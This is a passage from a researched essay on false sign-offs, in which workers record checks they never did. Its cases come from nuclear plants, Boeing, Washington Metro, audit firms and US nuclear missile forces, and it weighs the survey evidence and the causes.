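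Rounds at other plants have since failed in the same way. At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, contractors were responsible for fire-watch tours, patrols that a plant adds when its normal fire protection is out of action. A security officer noticed that a door alarm he usually received during a round had not sounded. The company checked the card readers and found many tours that were recorded as complete but never made, according to Herald-Guide's *Waterford 3 contractors falsified inspection records*. The false entries went back ten months. Schleifstein (2015), in *Nuclear Plant Contractors Faked 10 Months of Inspection Records*, reports the NRC's finding that a supervisor deliberately failed to act when told of the suspicions.

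At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, at least 13 operators skipped rounds between August and October 2016 and typed equipment readings into an electronic log anyway. The NRC found the violations in an inspection and proposed a $145,000 fine. It knew of no equipment fault that went unnoticed as a result (NRC, 2018). If faults are rare, none would be expected to go unnoticed in three months, so this is weak evidence about whether the rounds were worth doing.

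In a case at the Hatch plant, also in Georgia, the records from a dosimeter, which measures the wearer's exposure to radiation, were more revealing than door records. A senior technician was supposed to survey parts of the plant for radiation in 2021, and staff and contractors relied on his figures before entering those areas. The company noticed that some of his readings were identical to earlier ones for the same places, and he admitted that he had submitted four surveys without walking the areas. The company then found four more by checking his dosimeter, which had not recorded the expected dose that other technicians picked up when they surveyed those areas. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Office of Investigations Report 2-2023-003 and Apparent Violation* (2024) sets out this evidence. The agency issued a formal violation notice that August, according to NRC's *Escalated Enforcement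 Actions Issued to Individuals*.

### A Boeing test and a missing life raft

A person, not a machine, noticed the problem with Boeing's 787 inspections. In April 2024, Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it might not have completed some required inspections on certain 787s. The inspections confirm adequate electrical bonding and grounding where the wings join the body, which helps protect the aircraft from lightning and static electricity. The FAA opened an inquiry, made public in May, into whether Boeing had completed the inspections and whether employees had falsified records. Scott Stocker, who ran the 787 programme, told staff in an email that a colleague had seen something irregular and reported it. Boeing concluded that several people had recorded a required test as complete without doing it.

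Boeing said its engineers saw no immediate danger to aircraft in service. The FAA said Boeing was reinspecting every 787 still in production and would have to produce a plan for those already flying. Repeating the test shows whether a joint is sound now, but if the joint passes, the result can't show whether anyone tested it the first time. Without a witness or a stored instrument reading, most false entries on good joints would be impossible to identify.

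Sometimes the condition of an aircraft shows that a sign-off was wrong. For *Identification, Evaluation, and Causal Factor Determination of Maintenance Errors*, Harper and Bliss (2023) surveyed and interviewed American airline mechanics, one of whom described an aircraft that the airline sent on a long flight over water. Such flights require special equipment and an inspection before departure. Maintenance staff signed for the inspection, although the aircraft had no life rafts and wasn't approved for such flights. Harper and Bliss attribute the error to complacency and lack of attention, which would make it closer to rubber-stamping than to forgery.

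### Were the signers simply dishonest?

Wiedefeld told Metro's board that the review had revealed "flagrant misconduct". Someone who signs for a round he knows he skipped is being dishonest, but the cases vary in how well they support individual dishonesty as the main explanation. If it were the main explanation, false entries should follow particular people from job to job, and an organisation could end the problem by replacing them.

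The Hatch case fits it best. The technician said that copying earlier results was common practice and that he had been trained to use the most cautious figures, but neither the company nor the NRC found anyone who confirmed this. His colleagues would have incriminated themselves by agreeing with him, but their dosimeter readings, which showed that they had done the surveys, are harder to explain away. He also said that he had been unwell and busy on some of the days in question.

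A few bad hires don't explain the Metro cases well, because nearly half the department's staff faced discipline. Inspectors blamed workload and pressure from above. One said that supervisors sometimes assigned him far more switches than he could reach in the time, that much of the form came already filled in, and that he had been told not to enter any changes to the measurements. A second said that supervisors became angry when someone reported a defect serious enough to slow the trains, and asked why the inspector hadn't found it earlier. He said that people recorded "red" defects, which usually require repairs or slower trains, as "yellow". He also said a supervisor took him for drug and alcohol testing as part of an effort to discredit his reports.

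Both men were giving evidence in an inquiry that could cost inspectors their jobs, so they had a reason to blame their bosses. The federal investigators had reached the same conclusion about workload on their own, though, mostly before the derailment. Metro also disciplined supervisors and managers, and Wiedefeld condemned any who had encouraged the practice or retaliated against people who objected. But the second inspector's record suggests that honest reporting was possible under the same supervisors, although it took much more work and apparently some courage. WTOP reports that he found more than 180 red conditions in one inspection of an Orange Line track near East Falls Church and spent three days entering them in the database.

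The nuclear reports also describe a lack of time. At one plant, managers worked out that operators could not reasonably finish their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to put on and take off protective clothing each time they entered and left a controlled area. At several plants, operators who had to do more than one round per shift did the first rigorously and the second much more casually. The effort model would predict less care on the second round, because operators had found everything in order only hours earlier.

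A few of the signers may not have lied. Some operators told their companies they thought a signature on a log meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the signer. The NRC's remedies include clarifying what a signature means and confirming that staff can finish the rounds in the time allowed.

Whether a second person is present can also affect whether a check gets done. At Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant that had already closed, a senior technician did not test night-shift workers for radiation exposure between January and September 2016 and falsified the records. On nights when a second technician was on duty, the workers were tested, according to AP's *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017). Perhaps the colleague did the tests, or the first technician did them because someone would notice if he didn't.

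Harper and Bliss's interviews suggest that routine is one cause. Mechanics said that simple, repetitive tasks led people to work without the instructions, and that pressure to return aircraft to service quickly led some to take shortcuts. The Bedford pilots had probably come to believe that skipping checks was safe, because every takeoff without a full check had gone well. A mechanic who has done the same task hundreds of times can learn the same thing. People experience Rasmussen's drift towards the limit of safety as this kind of repeated success.

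Firing the signer is therefore sensible in some of these cases but inadequate in others. An organisation can find out which kind it has by watching an honest, experienced employee try to do the full task in the time allowed. If the employee can't finish, the next person in the job will face the same choice between an incomplete form and a false one.

### What electronic records solved, and how people get round them

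Card readers and recorders made it easy to check where staff had been, on every shift and long afterwards. Before them, a supervisor would have had to follow the operator round the plant. The NRC's national comparison in 1993 depended on door records that plants already held. The possibility of such a comparison may itself deter false sign-offs, although none of these reports measures how much.

These records only help if somebody reads them. The Waterford card readers had been recording the missing tours for months before one officer wondered about a silent alarm. Similarly, a Metro measuring vehicle detected track that was too wide near Smithsonian station in 2015, but nobody repaired it, and a train derailed there about a month later.

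Replacing paper forms with electronic ones does much less to prevent false entries. At Vogtle, operators entered readings for equipment they had not visited, and the electronic log accepted them. Requiring a door record of the visit before the log accepts a reading would prevent this, but an operator could still open the door without going in and enter the previous day's figures. A nurse can similarly get around a scanner by scanning a copied wristband. Electronic records also make copying easier, since staff can duplicate an earlier survey in seconds, although the identical figures may later reveal the copying, as they did at Hatch.

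Records are harder to fake when the work itself produces them. A door record shows only that a card opened a door. The Hatch dosimeter showed whether its wearer had been in a particular radiation field, and the Gulfstream's recorder showed how far the controls moved. To fake a complete control check on that recorder, a pilot would have to move all the controls fully in both directions, which is nearly the same as doing the check. A real check also requires the pilot to notice if something feels wrong.

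People can also falsify the evidence that an instrument is reliable. In May 2024 Mistras Group, an inspection company, reached a settlement with the NRC over an apparent violation involving deliberately falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. An honest technician could record exactly what such an instrument displayed and still produce a wrong result, and comparing the technician's log with the instrument's stored reading would not reveal the error.

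The most recent examples come from truck drivers' logs of their working hours. Since the end of 2017, most long-distance drivers in the United States have had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records driving time automatically, largely because paper logs were easy to falsify. Some drivers have responded by disconnecting the device or recording part of their driving under another person's account. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whose members inspect trucks at the roadside across North America, made false driver logs a focus of its annual inspection campaign in 2025 and tampering with the devices a focus in 2026. Engine data can show that a truck moved but not who drove it, and the same weakness would affect any automatic log, including one for inspections, that depends on people to identify themselves.

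### Where nobody compared the records

Nearly all of these cases came to light because of a crash, a suspicious colleague or a manager who decided to look. They show that pencil-whipping happens in well-regulated industries and give some idea of why, but they can't show how common it is elsewhere. A plant that never compares its logs with its door records will have no known false entries, whether or not its entries are true.

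Accident cases also exaggerate the link between skipped checks and harm. Investigators read the Bedford recorder because the aircraft had crashed, and they had no reason to read those of other crews who skipped the check just as often but never left the gust lock on. The NBAA study is the only one here that starts from a large set of ordinary flights, and it had to leave out the 99% of operators that didn't monitor their data.

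Survey evidence helps a little. In Harper and Bliss's survey, 42.5% of the 47 mechanics who answered the question said they had seen maintenance steps overlooked or left undone at least "sometimes". But only 71 of 1,000 mechanics replied to the survey, and 48 of those worked on the right kind of aircraft. Several mechanics may have seen the same incident, and the question covered honest forgetting as well as false sign-offs. Harper and Bliss also requested the FAA's compliance letters to the four largest American airlines but got them for only three, because the FAA office overseeing Delta Air Lines declined. One passage of their paper counts 44 instances of tasks not performed and another counts 31, without explaining the difference.

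An organisation with door records can use them to get a much better estimate with little effort. Suppose a plant picks 300 signed rounds at random, compares each with the door records and finds no mismatch. If 1% of all its signed rounds were false in a way the door records would reveal, the chance of finding no mismatch would be less than 5%. The plant could then be fairly confident that the true rate of such false sign-offs was below 1%. The comparison would not detect operators who entered the room but didn't look.

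Outside inspectors can compare sign-offs with machine records when an organisation might not choose to do so itself. In early 2026, NRC officials proposed cutting the agency's annual inspection hours at nuclear plants by 40%, according to an internal document described in the CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). The inspectors based permanently at each plant would stay. If the cut goes ahead, the NRC will probably report fewer falsification cases, even if operators skip as many rounds as before.

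## What auditors admit in anonymous surveys

Most office work leaves nothing like a door record. When an auditor signs for matching forty invoices to a company's ledger, her location doesn't show whether she matched all forty or only three. Researchers have therefore mostly surveyed auditors anonymously, and many auditors have admitted signing for work they had not done.

### Signatures and hours

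A financial audit ends in an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Auditors cannot examine every transaction, so they follow an audit programme, a list of tests such as counting part of the stock or matching a sample of expenses to invoices. Staff in their first few years do most of the tests and sign each step as they finish it. A senior auditor or manager then reviews the papers and signs again, and the partner relies on those signatures when signing the opinion.

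The manager or partner also approves a time budget, which sets how many hours the work should take. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) explains that firms watch these hours closely because staff time is their main cost, competition has pushed fees down, and hours are much easier to measure than audit quality. An overrun appears on the timesheet within days, but a skipped test may never be discovered, since the part of the accounts it covers usually contains no serious error.

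Leaving out a required step counts as premature sign-off only if the auditor signs for it, no other step covers it and the file doesn't note the omission. An auditor who drops a redundant test and says so in the file has not signed off prematurely. With some other shortcuts, the auditor does the test she signs for, but less well than the file suggests. She may accept a client's weak explanation for an odd figure, or replace an awkward invoice in the sample with an easier one.

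Auditors can also get round the budget by working unpaid. In under-reporting, the auditor finishes the test properly but leaves some of the hours off her timesheet. Firms forbid this. It does no immediate harm to the audit, but it harms later ones because planners use the recorded hours to set future budgets. Suppose a task takes 50 hours and the budget allows 40. The auditor works all 50 and records 40. Next year's planner sees that the job fitted its budget and, under pressure to lower the fee, allows 38. Whoever gets the task then has to hide 12 hours, ask for more time or leave something out.

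Auditors in Pierce and Sweeney's survey left about 5.4 hours unreported for every 100 they charged correctly, mostly by working in their own time. Those who under-reported most were not noticeably more likely to sign off prematurely (the correlation was 0.07). If under-reporting leads to skipped tests, it may do so mainly by making other people's budgets too tight.

### Who admitted what

John Rhode surveyed 1,526 American public accountants for a commission on auditors' responsibilities and published the results in 1978. A majority admitted that they had at some time signed for a required step without doing it, a practice called premature sign-off. *Dysfunctional Audit Behaviour* (Paino, Ismail and Smith, 2010) gives Rhode's figure for auditors with more than three years' experience as 60%. It also cites a 1982 survey by Alderman and Deitrick in which only 31% of auditors at the eight largest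 firms acknowledged that premature sign-off happened. More auditors should know of the practice than have done it, so the two surveys probably differed in their wording, their samples or how candid the respondents were.

Later American results were just as uneven. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, concluded from questionnaires at the largest firms that the practice was not uncommon but did not appear to be frequent. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reports that about 58% of those auditors had signed off prematurely at some point in their careers. The same paper cites a 1997 survey by Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, in which 78% of 119 audit seniors admitted doing so at least once in the previous year.

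*The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) reports a postal survey of every audit senior in Ireland at three of the six largest firms. Pierce and Sweeney repeated much of it in 1999 with juniors as well as seniors, and 130 of the 316 people they wrote to replied. They asked how often respondents signed off a required step without completing the work or noting the omission, when no other step covered it. The five possible answers ranged from "never" to "nearly always".

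Paino and colleagues adapted the Irish questionnaire for 244 Malaysian auditors, from new staff to partners, in late 2007. They report that 57% admitted premature sign-off. A less reliable figure, from their table comparing countries, is that 40% cut the quality of their work at least sometimes to meet a budget. Their own breakdown gives 7% for partners and managers and 30% for everyone else, so the overall rate cannot be above 30%.

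| Survey | Who answered | Period or scale | Admitted premature sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode, 1978 | US accountants with over three years' experience | At some time | 60% |
| Raghunathan | 409 US auditors | At some point in career | About 58% |
| Malone and Roberts, 1996 | US auditors | Any answer but "never" | 25% |
| Otley and Pierce | Irish audit seniors | Any answer but "never" | 60% |
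| Reckers and colleagues, 1997 | 119 US audit seniors | In the previous year | 78% |
| Pierce and Sweeney | 130 Irish juniors and seniors | Any answer but "never" | 72% |
| Herrbach, 2001 | French audit seniors | Any answer but "never" | 8% |
| Paino and colleagues | 244 Malaysian auditors of all ranks | Whether they had done it | 57% |

These figures show no clear trend. The American rates go from 58% to 25% to 78% within six years, which is more likely to reflect different samples and questions than changes in auditing. Pierce and Sweeney note that Malone and Roberts in the United States and Herrbach in France used the same question as the Irish surveys. Yet almost all the French seniors denied premature sign-off, while reporting more of four other shortcuts, such as accepting weak explanations, than the Irish did. Perhaps French auditors took a signature more seriously than the work behind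 it, or perhaps they were more reluctant to admit to premature sign-off.

The admission rate depends as much on the cutoff as on the question's wording. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 72% admitted premature sign-off at least "rarely", 24% at least "sometimes", and 3% "often" or "nearly always". Compared with the earlier Irish survey, the share who had ever done it rose from 60% to 72%, but the average score on the five-point scale fell slightly, from 2.06 to 2.02. The same answers could therefore be reported as an increase or as no change. The later survey also included juniors, but their answers differed little from the seniors'.

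More respondents admit to taking shortcuts when a survey lists more of them. Pierce and Sweeney listed ten, and 84% of respondents admitted to at least one at least sometimes. The earlier Irish survey listed four, and the figure was 64%.

None of these surveys measured the share of signatures that are false, which a partner relying on those signatures needs to know. An answer of "rarely" could mean one step in a thousand or one in twenty. Even a low rate could leave a false signature somewhere in an audit with hundreds of steps.

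### How far to believe the answers

People usually understate their own misconduct. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 28% of respondents said they never signed off prematurely, but only 6% believed that auditors in general never did. Some researchers treat answers about others as a better guide to what respondents do. But those answers may overstate how common premature sign-off is, because several people can know about the same colleague's shortcut.

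In *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) asked auditors at the four largest British firms how far they agreed with statements about auditors in general, rather than about their own conduct. They received 145 usable replies from 167 questionnaires. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), the statement that auditors under budget pressure sign off prematurely averaged 3.17, close to "no opinion". Respondents agreed much more strongly that auditors do unrecorded work in their own time (2.01).

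The surveyed auditors mostly disagreed that auditors claim to have performed controls they didn't perform, with an average score of 3.89. Trainees disagreed more strongly (4.19) than experienced auditors (3.72). Trainees do much of the testing and experienced auditors review it, so the reviewers may have seen false entries that the trainees would not admit to. They may also be more willing to blame juniors. The statements were about auditors in general, so the survey gives no admission rate to compare with the others. One senior auditor said that the time booked for an audit usually covered the fieldwork but not the review.

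### Experiments with invented audits

A survey can show that auditors with tight budgets admit to more shortcuts, but not that the budget is the cause. Researchers have tried to test whether it is by describing an imaginary audit and randomly varying one or two details between participants.

In *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Bernardi and Arnold presented a hypothetical case to 342 seniors and 152 managers in 40 American offices of five of the six largest firms. In the case, a senior auditor has used nearly all her hours for checking inventory, a major item in the client's accounts. She feels uncomfortable stopping there, but her supervisor refuses to extend the budget. The versions differed in whether the whole audit was slightly or well over budget, and in whether she had a reputation for meeting budgets or for frequently missing them. Participants divided 100 points among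 four things she might do, according to how likely each was.

On average, respondents gave 33 points to finishing the work and reporting all the extra hours, 41 to finishing and reporting some of them, and 19 to finishing and reporting none. They gave only 7 to premature sign-off, meaning stopping when the budget ran out and signing anyway, and this figure stayed between 6.6 and 7.1 in all four versions of the scenario. A record of missed budgets raised the estimate for hiding some of the hours from 38.5 to 44.3, but had no effect on the estimate for premature sign-off. Arnold and colleagues later gave a similar scenario to 200 partners and managers in seven western European countries. A record of missed budgets was again associated with more under-reporting but not with more premature sign-off, and both practices varied by country.

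Auditors apparently expect a colleague to work evenings rather than sign off on work she has not done. However, the story they read makes premature sign-off unattractive, because the item is important, the senior already has doubts about it, and the colleague has never had a significant problem with the quality of her work. Their answers are weak evidence of whether she would skip a dull test that she expected to find nothing.

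The risk of an error seems to affect whether auditors take shortcuts. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004) varied budget pressure and the risk that the accounts were wrong. According to Nehme and colleagues' summary, budget pressure made auditors more willing to accept doubtful evidence, and auditors under pressure tended to cut the sample when the risk was low. The effort models predict that auditors will cut back where there is little to find, and audit firms tell staff to do so, provided that they record the change.

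There is less evidence on the chance of getting caught. In 1986, Margheim and Pany varied the strength of a firm's quality control in a study of 170 members of the American accountants' institute. According to Bernardi and Arnold, stronger controls did not reduce under-reporting or premature sign-off in that study. In all 16 comparisons, participants said they would be less likely than a typical assistant to do these things, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would do if they thought nobody would check.

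### Pressure, personality or culture

Auditors often blame tight time budgets for their shortcuts. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that shortcuts and under-reporting of hours increased sharply as budgets neared the point seniors considered unattainable. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan, in a 2006 study cited by Nehme and colleagues, found that premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell when budgets were extremely tight. Perhaps auditors stop trying to meet a hopeless budget and report the overrun.

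Budget pressure probably doesn't fully explain premature sign-off. Between the two Irish surveys, the share of auditors who said they cut quality at least sometimes to meet a budget fell from 36% to 19%, but premature sign-off hardly changed. Pierce and Sweeney conclude that something other than tight budgets was causing it.

One possible cause of premature sign-off is the belief that a step is pointless. The Malaysian auditors rated this as a more important cause than the time budget (4.05 against 3.83 out of 5), and Raghunathan's respondents cited these two reasons most often. *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), a study of newly qualified British accountants, also linked shortcuts to work that seemed unimportant. Auditors in Ireland and Malaysia said premature sign-off was most common in testing a client's internal controls and checking expenses,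 and least common in checking cash.

Pierce and Sweeney's respondents reported more documentation for control tests than for any other part of the audit, and also more premature sign-off. This contradicts Paino and colleagues' view that auditors skip control tests because these require little paperwork. Control tests examine whether the client's procedures work, not the figures in the accounts directly, so a busy junior may find it harder to see their purpose. But an auditor who has skipped a step also has good reason to decide afterwards that it was unnecessary.

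Personality explains some of the variation among auditors. Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, gave New Zealand auditors several hypothetical audits and a test for "Type A" traits such as competitiveness and impatience. Personality was related to both premature sign-off and accepting weak explanations, while budget pressure was related only to premature sign-off. In Ireland, men reported more superficial reviews and thinner documentation than women. Firms can do little with such findings except choose staff differently, which would not fix budgets that are too short for the work.

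Svanberg and Öhman (2013) surveyed auditors at firms in Sweden for *Auditors' time pressure*. Auditors reported fewer shortcuts at firms that had a stronger ethical environment and punished breaches, and more at firms that demanded obedience to authority. The obedience result suggests that juniors may cut corners because a superior wants the job finished rather than because they reject the rules. Under-reporting was related to budget pressure but not to ethical culture.

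In *Underreporting and premature sign-off in public accounting*, accountants who saw a greater chance of reward were more likely to under-report their hours but not more likely to sign off prematurely. Most auditors seem to regard hidden overtime as a favour to the firm and a false signature as a lie. *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms*, which draws on interviews with partners and seniors, treats under-reporting as a way for staff and firms to cope with tight budgets. Firms benefit from the unpaid work even when their policies forbid it. However, Bernardi and Arnold found that expected honesty about hours was higher at firms that built overtime into base salary than at firms that paid it as reported or not at all.

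These are nearly all correlations between answers each auditor gave on the same questionnaire. An auditor who resents the job may rate the budget as impossible, the firm as unethical and her own shortcuts as frequent, without one causing another. The most plausible reading is that pressure leaves auditors short of time, while their view of each test and their superiors' attitudes affect which work they skip and whether they admit it. *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* is consistent with this, since it linked shortcuts to time pressure, to a firm culture that tolerated them and to work that seemed unimportant.

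### The second review

A firm that audits an American public company may not let the client use the audit report until the audit has passed an engagement quality review. In this review, an experienced auditor from outside the audit team examines the team's main judgements, discusses them with the partner in charge, reads selected working papers and decides whether to approve. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, sets the standard for these reviews and inspects firms.

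The reviewer doesn't repeat the tests. She can notice that the team accepted a doubtful valuation, but if a junior signed for forty invoices and looked at only three, the papers she reviews still show forty. She also sees the team's conclusion before forming her own, like a nurse who double-checks a medication after being told the first nurse's result.

PCAOB inspectors also work from the file, although they can question the team. In results released in 2025, they judged that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support at least one of their opinions. That share was down from 46% the year before, and for the four largest firms it fell from 26% to 20%. The rules required a quality reviewer to approve each of these audits before the firm issued its report.

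Those rates do not measure how often auditors skip steps. A team can do every test on its list and still gather too little evidence, and a file with a false signature on a routine test can pass inspection. Inspectors also pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The results don't show what share of problems reviewers catch either, because nobody counts the problems that reviewers found and the team fixed before the report came out. They do show that a second senior auditor can approve work with serious gaps, just as consulting firms have signed off internally on reports that turned out to contain AI errors.

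Sometimes the second review is recorded but never done. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers. It found that the firm had broken auditing standards in work that clients used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied the papers from a client's earlier audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a quality reviewer had reviewed and approved the work.

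The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing the companies it regulates. Clients had to find new auditors, and some needed earlier accounts audited again.

The surveys could hardly have detected this, because they asked employees, mostly at the largest firms, about shortcuts taken against firm policy, while at BF Borgers the owner gave the instruction. Copied papers leave traces, as the repeated track measurements did at Metro, but someone has to compare one year's file with the next. An engagement quality reviewer could do that in an afternoon, but the audit firm chooses and pays that reviewer, just as the client pays the audit firm. A field experiment on environmental auditors in India tested what happens when a similar tie is removed.

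## Inquiries into US nuclear missile crews

By January 2014, US Air Force investigators had found text messages in which nuclear missile officers sent each other test answers. This was more direct evidence than investigators usually have of an auditor's false signature, which tends to stay hidden unless the auditor admits it or somebody compares the files. The inquiry that followed, and the others into American nuclear forces between 2007 and 2014, could examine phones, question serving staff and read classified records. However, the investigators mostly reported to the organisation they were investigating.

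### The job and the monthly tests

In 2014, the United States had 450 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos around three air bases: Malmstrom in Montana, Minot in North Dakota and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. Launch officers, mostly in their twenties, work in pairs in underground control centres, usually eight shifts a month. They monitor the missiles, deal with maintenance and security problems, and must be ready to carry out a launch order, though no crew has ever received a real one.

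The Air Force relied on tests to find out whether missile crews could do their job. According to *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), each officer took three written tests a month, with about 30 questions each, and a simulator session. One subject was emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles. The pass mark was 90%, or 27 questions out of 30. These tests were a mandatory review step that checked the officer instead of a piece of work.

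Many officers believed that a score of 27 was not enough. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that in some cases test scores alone had decided who got promoted. According to the Department of Defense's independent review (2014), led by a retired Air Force general and a retired admiral, crews also tried to excel partly so that they could become instructors, who worked two shifts a month underground instead of eight.

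An officer with a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will pass a 30-question test about 94% of the time but get a perfect score only about 21% of the time. Her chance of three perfect scores in one month is about 1%. An officer who comfortably met the Air Force's standard would therefore need help almost every month to get all three perfect scores.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

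The Air Force's Office of Special Investigations discovered the cheating during an investigation into illegal drug use, when it found test material on the phones of officers at Malmstrom. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators nicknamed the four officers at the centre "the librarians". The four sent answers to colleagues by text message, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Three of the four were also under investigation over drugs. The evidence on the phones dated from November 2011 to November 2013.

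Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's missiles and nuclear bombers, appointed Lieutenant General Mike Holmes from the training command to run an inquiry. The number of officers involved changed several times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* gives the earliest figure, and Raatz (2014) gives the next in *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action*. Most of the later figures come from the Pentagon briefing, and Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*, explains how they fit together.

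| Announced in 2014 | Officers | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 34 | Those known to have cheated, or to have known and kept quiet |
| 30 January | 92 | The same, after further investigation |
| 27 March | 79 | Cases that Holmes's team substantiated, out of 88 it reviewed |
| 27 March | 82 | Substantiated cases by the day of the briefing |
| 27 March | 100 | Everyone investigated: 82 substantiated, 9 cleared, 9 still open |

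The figure of 91, which also appeared that week, can refer to two different groups. Wilson used it for the 82 substantiated cases and nine cleared ones that had passed to commanders. In news reports that 91 officers were implicated, it was probably the 100 officers minus the nine cleared. A Department of Defense news story (2014) said that the Air Force would discipline 91 officers. That was wrong or premature, because the first group includes nine officers whom the Air Force had cleared and the second includes nine whose cases it had not yet decided.

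James laid much of the blame on silence and said that one person speaking up could have made a big difference. But according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, only five of the 79 had merely known about the cheating. Another three had asked for answers without getting them. The other 71 had sent or received test material, so reporting the cheating would have meant reporting themselves.

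### Perfect scores and tolerated help

Holmes's team concluded that commanders had contradicted themselves by pressing young officers for perfect results "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might otherwise fall short, according to the inquiry report quoted in the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The investigators thought this blurred the line between acceptable help and cheating. They also found evidence that instructors at Vandenberg, the California base where all missile officers trained, had led students to expect help with tests once they joined a missile wing.

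It is less clear how much the commanders knew. Wilson told reporters that the commanders he had removed were unaware of the cheating "in any way, shape or form", but should have been aware. Yet 60.2% of the missile officers who answered the inquiry's survey agreed, at least to some extent, that their squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and 10.4% declined to answer the question. Both could be true if leaders knew about milder kinds of help but not about the text messages. The survey also recorded only what officers believed their leaders knew. However, one crew member described the squadron's leaders as an earlier generation of cheaters, and if that is right, they would have known about the cheating from their own experience.

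The inquiry also blamed commanders for micromanaging. A reporter asked how the same people could have supervised their crews both too closely and too little. Wilson replied that crews were phoning their squadron commander for permission on decisions a lieutenant should make, while the commander didn't know what was going on in the squadron. This is plausible, because a commander who spends the day approving minor decisions has less time to look into why so many officers get every question right.

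### Why nearly everyone passed the retest

In mid-January, the Air Force made the missile crews retake the test within days. Of the 472 officers who took it, 95.6% passed and 21 failed, a result that a Pentagon spokesman described as in line with the historical average. The 34 officers under suspicion did not take it. Most of the 58 whom investigators identified in the following two weeks probably did, since the Air Force said that no one who missed the test because of leave was involved in the case.

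With so much cheating, the pass rate might have been expected to drop on the retest, but Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass and that they had cheated to get 100%. The retest supports him for most officers, but not all. Its 95.6% pass rate is close to the 94% in the example above, where perfect scores are uncommon. The share of perfect scores before and during the retest would have been much better evidence of cheating, but only the pass rate was announced.

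A pass still showed that an officer knew most of the material. A perfect score no longer showed much more, because it could come from knowledge, luck or answers a friend had sent by phone. Yet commanders compared officers by differences above the pass mark, so they relied most on the scores that had become least informative. Cheating also hid gaps in knowledge. Instructors can use wrong answers to decide what to teach next, and Wilson said that fear of failure had kept airmen from identifying their weaknesses and working on them.

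The independent review also questioned the tests themselves. Navy personnel told its members that exams included obscure questions and required them to memorise checklists that nobody should perform from memory. Sailors also said that if too many people passed, outsiders would call the exam too easy, so examiners made it harder. The reviewers found similar problems in Air Force testing. They compared Malmstrom with a Navy cheating case at Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors' promotion prospects depended on one exam, and concluded that in both places the tests had come to decide careers rather than measure competence.

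This account is weakened by the reviewers' choice of two places where people had cheated, without comparing them with places where people took equally important exams honestly. About half of Malmstrom's launch officers were never implicated, although they worked under the same commanders and faced the same tests. Pressure for perfect scores gave officers a motive to cheat, but cheating was also convenient because they had phones and four people willing to supply the answers.

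### Six warheads nobody missed

The pressure on missile crews had grown after the opposite failure, in which people hardly checked at all. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six cruise missiles under each wing. None of the twelve should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

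Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the storage crew did not check properly and none of the other three groups followed the procedure. The radar navigator was supposed to check every missile but spot-checked only one, on the side without warheads, according to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, the Air Force's own inquiry.

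The mistake began with planning. Staff at Minot had replaced one set of six missiles with another, but the change did not reach all the documents that crews worked from. The crews therefore collected a set that still had its warheads.

Four checks make a miss very unlikely only if they are independent. At Minot, everyone expected missiles without warheads, and each crew could assume that the one before had looked. Sagan gives both problems, a common cause of failure and shirking, as reasons to doubt redundant safeguards. The check did work at Barksdale, where the crew responsible for towing the missiles to the storage area followed the procedure and found the warheads.

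The procedure had been eroding for years. The storage crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work under way, but crews had got used to hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Staff had once marked missiles without warheads with orange cones and signs on several sides, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews handling bomber weapons to compare serial numbers and sign a form at each handover. Some staff told the Defense Science Board's team that they did not think "verify" meant physically looking. Inspectors missed these changes, partly because they sometimes asked a base to prepare only one aircraft. This closely matches Rasmussen's account of drift, in which each change saves a little effort and nothing bad happens for a long time.

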